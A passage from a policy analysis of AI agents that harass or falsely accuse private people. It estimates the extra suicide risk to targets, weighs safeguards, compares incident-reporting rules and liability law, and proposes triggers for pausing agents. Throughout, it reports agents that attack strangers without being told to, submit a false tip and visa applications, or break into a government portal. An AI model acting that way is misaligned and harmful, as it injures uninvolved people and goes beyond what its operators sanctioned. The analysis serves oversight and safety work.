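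The figure for approval would be right if 60% of incidents were unprompted attacks or careless accusations and operators stopped five in six of them. Perfect screening would prevent about as many deaths as approval, because half of the extra deaths are in the high-risk group, but it would prevent far fewer attempts and is impossible in practice. The 45% figure is in line with the prediction models described earlier, which used medical records.

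Combining approval with contact limits would leave about 0.05 extra deaths and 2.3 extra attempts. Adding the two reductions together would overstate the benefit, because the limits can help only people approval didn't protect.

Screening would work better if nearly all the risk were in a small, easily recognised group. This is the case when a hospital uses an agent to contact its own psychiatric patients, so the hospital should give them additional protection.

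### Extra protection for minors

Age is a better basis for extra protection than a guess about someone's mental health. School pages and team lists often reveal it, and mistaking an adult for a child does little harm. An agent also rarely has a good reason to publish claims about a named child.

If 100 of the 1,000 targets are adolescents, we would expect 7.7 extra suicide attempts at SAMHSA's rates, including 2.0 among the adolescents. A rule that kept agents away from adolescents would prevent 26% of the extra attempts while covering 10% of the targets. If agents recognised only half of the adolescents, it would prevent 13%. The argument for the rule is weaker for deaths, because adolescents die by suicide less often than adults do.

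OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for how ChatGPT should support the teenagers who use it. A 15-year-old whom someone else's agent is writing about needs a separate rule. That rule should not require everyone online to prove their age. Instead, the agent can treat a person as a minor whenever the evidence of their age is unclear, and let a human decide on any exceptions.

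### What the safeguards cost

Harassment is so rare that most of the messages blocked by even an accurate filter will be legitimate. If agents write 20 million messages a year about or to private people, and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, it will stop about 200,000 legitimate messages to protect at most 1,000 targets. Some of those messages would be complaints about a landlord or questions from a reporter. This is a strong reason for agents to pause for human approval when a message is flagged, instead of refusing to send it.

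Whistleblowing needs particular care. If a nurse asks an agent to help report a manager for falsifying safety records, a rule against accusing private people would protect the manager. The agent should help the nurse write to the regulator, show the nurse the exact text and let the nurse send it. An agent that decides by itself to report somebody is different, because the accused person has nobody to question.

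Monitoring also means that software, and sometimes staff, will read what people tell their agents, including medical and legal secrets. A developer can limit this by scanning only messages that leave the agent, deleting unflagged copies quickly and recording who opens the flagged ones. But scanning only these messages would miss an agent collecting facts about someone for later use.

A developer's controls don't affect people who have downloaded a model's weights and removed its safeguards. Stricter rules may push some operators to use such models. If a developer blocks 200 attacks that operators ordered, and the operators carry out half of them with another model, the developer has prevented 100. Filters and removal by platforms still work, because they apply to a message no matter which model wrote it.

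### Whether one suicide must be reported

The European Union, California and the White House have set three very different thresholds for reporting AI incidents.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Would one suicide count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A death or serious harm to health that its model led to, directly or indirectly | 10 days for a death, 15 for serious harm | Yes, if the developer reasonably suspects a link |
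| California's SB 53 | Among other things, a death or injury caused by loss of control of a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Possibly, after an unprompted attack |
| White House statement | Any incident involving its models | Immediately | Apparently, but the statement does not define "incident" |

The EU rule fits harassment best. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to harm such as a person's death, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). The law firm Freshfields points out that this guidance covers high-risk AI systems, not the separate duty on developers of general-purpose models. The code of practice explains that duty in detail and includes serious harm to mental health, so a suicide attempt would probably count as well.

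The code does not state how likely a link has to be. In the worked example, about 41% of suicides among harassed people within a year would be extra, which seems more than enough to justify a report. The deadline is a harder problem because it starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The code therefore commits companies to checking police reports, news and social media, but a private person's death may not appear in any of them.

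SB 53 does not define "loss of control". An agent that attacks a stranger without being told to might qualify, but an agent that obeys a malicious operator probably would not. The law also covers harm from catastrophic risk, which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or acted without meaningful oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to murder, assault, extortion or theft. Harassment is not on this list, so a faulty release that harassed 73,000 people could lead to about 460 extra suicide attempts and still fall outside this part of the law.

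In practice the threshold has been high. Fischer and Presta (2026) found in *AI Goes Off Script* that none of the year's agent break-ins had clearly met it. New York and Illinois will shorten the deadline to 72 hours in 2027 but use essentially the same definition.

After Anthropic disclosed the false tip and 20 visa applications that one of its models had submitted, the White House's AI task force announced in October 2026 that companies must immediately disclose incidents and remedy any harm, and called this "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, note that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce this. Days later, the task force put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a reporting process, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

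Companies have often been slow to disclose incidents when disclosure is voluntary. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then wrote to a general public inbox. A harassed person needs to know sooner than that if an accusation came from a faulty agent.

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and requiring independent investigations of the serious ones. Near misses would be especially informative about harassment, because deaths are too rare to learn from. GovAI also suggests trying legal protections for companies that report early. According to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software company Emergent, the task force is urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report. Any such protection should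 shield companies from penalties for the incident itself but leave the target of the harassment free to sue.

### Who is liable

California's AB 316, in effect since January 1, 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *Civil Code section 1714.46* still lets defendants present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and AGORA notes that they can also point to the fault of others. An operator sued over an article that an agent published could not use the agent's autonomy as a defense, but could still blame the developer, who could in turn blame the operator.

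The person suing must still prove the rest of the case. California law makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, as a California Senate analysis of the bill explains. Whether a developer took ordinary care depends partly on whether it could have foreseen the harm. Developers could more easily deny that such harm was foreseeable before February 2026, when an agent's attack on Shambaugh received international attention.

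An internal estimate of 1,000 targets a year might be used in court to prove that a developer knew of the risk, particularly if the developer did nothing afterwards. But the published cases already make the harm foreseeable, and a developer that estimated the risk and acted on it is in a much better position than one that chose not to estimate it.

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening cause, meaning a later voluntary act that breaks the link between the original wrong and the death. One exception is *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), in which a California appeal court allowed a claim where the defendant meant to cause serious distress and that distress was a substantial factor in the death, even if not the only one. This reasoning fits an operator who orders harassment, but is harder to apply to a developer, who seldom wants anyone to suffer.

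The closest recent case settled before a court decided the question. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her teenage son, who had used a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that in 2025 a federal judge ruled that the app could count as a product, so a claim about defects in its design could go ahead. The companies had failed to show at that stage that free-speech protections barred the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025). However, the judge dismissed a claim for intentionally inflicting emotional distress, Futurism reports. The court dismissed the case in January 2026 after the parties agreed to settle, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

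That lawsuit concerned a user of the product. An agent's target never chose the product or accepted its terms. This could make the developer's duty to the target harder to establish, but it also means the target did not agree to any risk.

Criminal law may matter too. In December, the Department of Justice (2026) issued guidance on how prosecutors will evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department expects companies to have rigorous internal controls and to find and fix problems quickly, although it does not intend to act as a "general regulator". A written rule for pausing an agent would be useful evidence of such controls if the company follows it.

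### How much risk is acceptable

Other industries have numerical limits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats an added risk of death of one in a million a year as broadly acceptable, and one in 10,000 a year as the most a member of the public should normally bear. Between these limits, a company has to reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

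These limits apply to everyone exposed to a hazard, not only the people it affects. Suppose 100,000 volunteer maintainers deal with agents and 500 of them become targets in a year. If being targeted raises a person's risk of death by an average of about 1 in 7,300, the added risk per maintainer is about 0.7 in a million. That would be broadly acceptable under the British limits, but the agents would still be expected to cause several extra suicide attempts. A developer should therefore limit the total number of extra attempts as well as the risk to each person.

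Cost can then help decide which safeguards to add. Suppose operators spend two minutes on each of 20 million approvals a year, and their time is worth $30 an hour. Approval then costs $20 million a year. If it prevents half of the harm, it costs $40 million per death prevented using the mean estimate of one extra death, and about $290 million using the median. US agencies typically value preventing a death at a little over $10 million. If the agent asks for approval only for threats and accusations, and these make up one message in 50, the cost per death prevented falls to $0.8 million using the mean and $5.9 million using the median. This narrower approval is worth having on either estimate, even before counting the attempts it prevents.

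Such a calculation cannot determine how much risk is acceptable, because the developer earns the money while strangers bear the risk. People who have been harassed should help set the limits. Consumer Reports similarly recommends that designers of anti-abuse tools involve the people affected by abuse from the beginning.

### When to release, pause and review

Tests before release can show whether the approval screen, contact limits and stop control work, but not whether harassment is rare enough. If any of these controls fails, or nobody is available to answer complaints, the developer should not release the agent.

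After that, a gradual release provides information that tests cannot. If 10,000 agents run for a month and harass people at the highest rate the recorded cases allow, there will be about 49 targets, so a careful scan should reveal the problem. The developer can then run a million agents for a month. We expect about eight targets at the rate assumed in the worked example and 167 at the high end of its range. More than 20 targets would almost certainly mean that the forecast was too low, and the developer should return to fewer agents.

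The triggers below suit the developer in the example, who runs ten million agents and expects 1,000 targets a year.

| Trigger | Action | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| An agent attacks or falsely accuses a private person | Stop the agent, remove its posts and tell the target | One hour from detection |
| Ten or more new targets in one day | Stop all agents from publishing and from contacting strangers | One hour |
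| More than twice the forecast number of targets in a month | Halt any wider release and revise the estimate | One week |
| A target mentions suicide, or someone reports an attempt or a death | Stop every agent acting toward that person, bring in a human and preserve the logs | Immediately |
| A new model, tool or memory feature | Repeat the tests and the gradual release | Before launch |

At 1,000 targets a year, a trigger of ten or more targets in one day would cause a false alarm only about once in five years. If a faulty update made harassment 100 times as common, there would be about 11 new targets an hour, and a continuous scan would reach the trigger in under an hour. If this continued for a day, there would be about 270 targets and 1.7 extra suicide attempts. If it continued for 72 days, as long as Anthropic needed to find the false tip, there would be almost 20,000 targets and about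 124 extra attempts.

The pause should remove agents' ability to publish and contact strangers but let them continue their other work. A developer will hesitate to shut down ten million agents over ten incidents, but would find it easier to impose this limited pause quickly.

No trigger requires proof that harassment caused a death, because such proof will rarely exist and waiting for it would let the same fault affect other people. The developer should report the case under whichever rules apply and let an independent investigator examine it. It should not relax the limits just because a year has passed without a known death.

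Before ending a pause, the developer should know what went wrong and show that the corrected agent behaves properly in a simulation of the same situation. It should then restart with a small number of agents. The person who approves the restart should not be responsible for the product's sales. If the developer cannot find the cause, the agents can still run, but without the ability to contact strangers.
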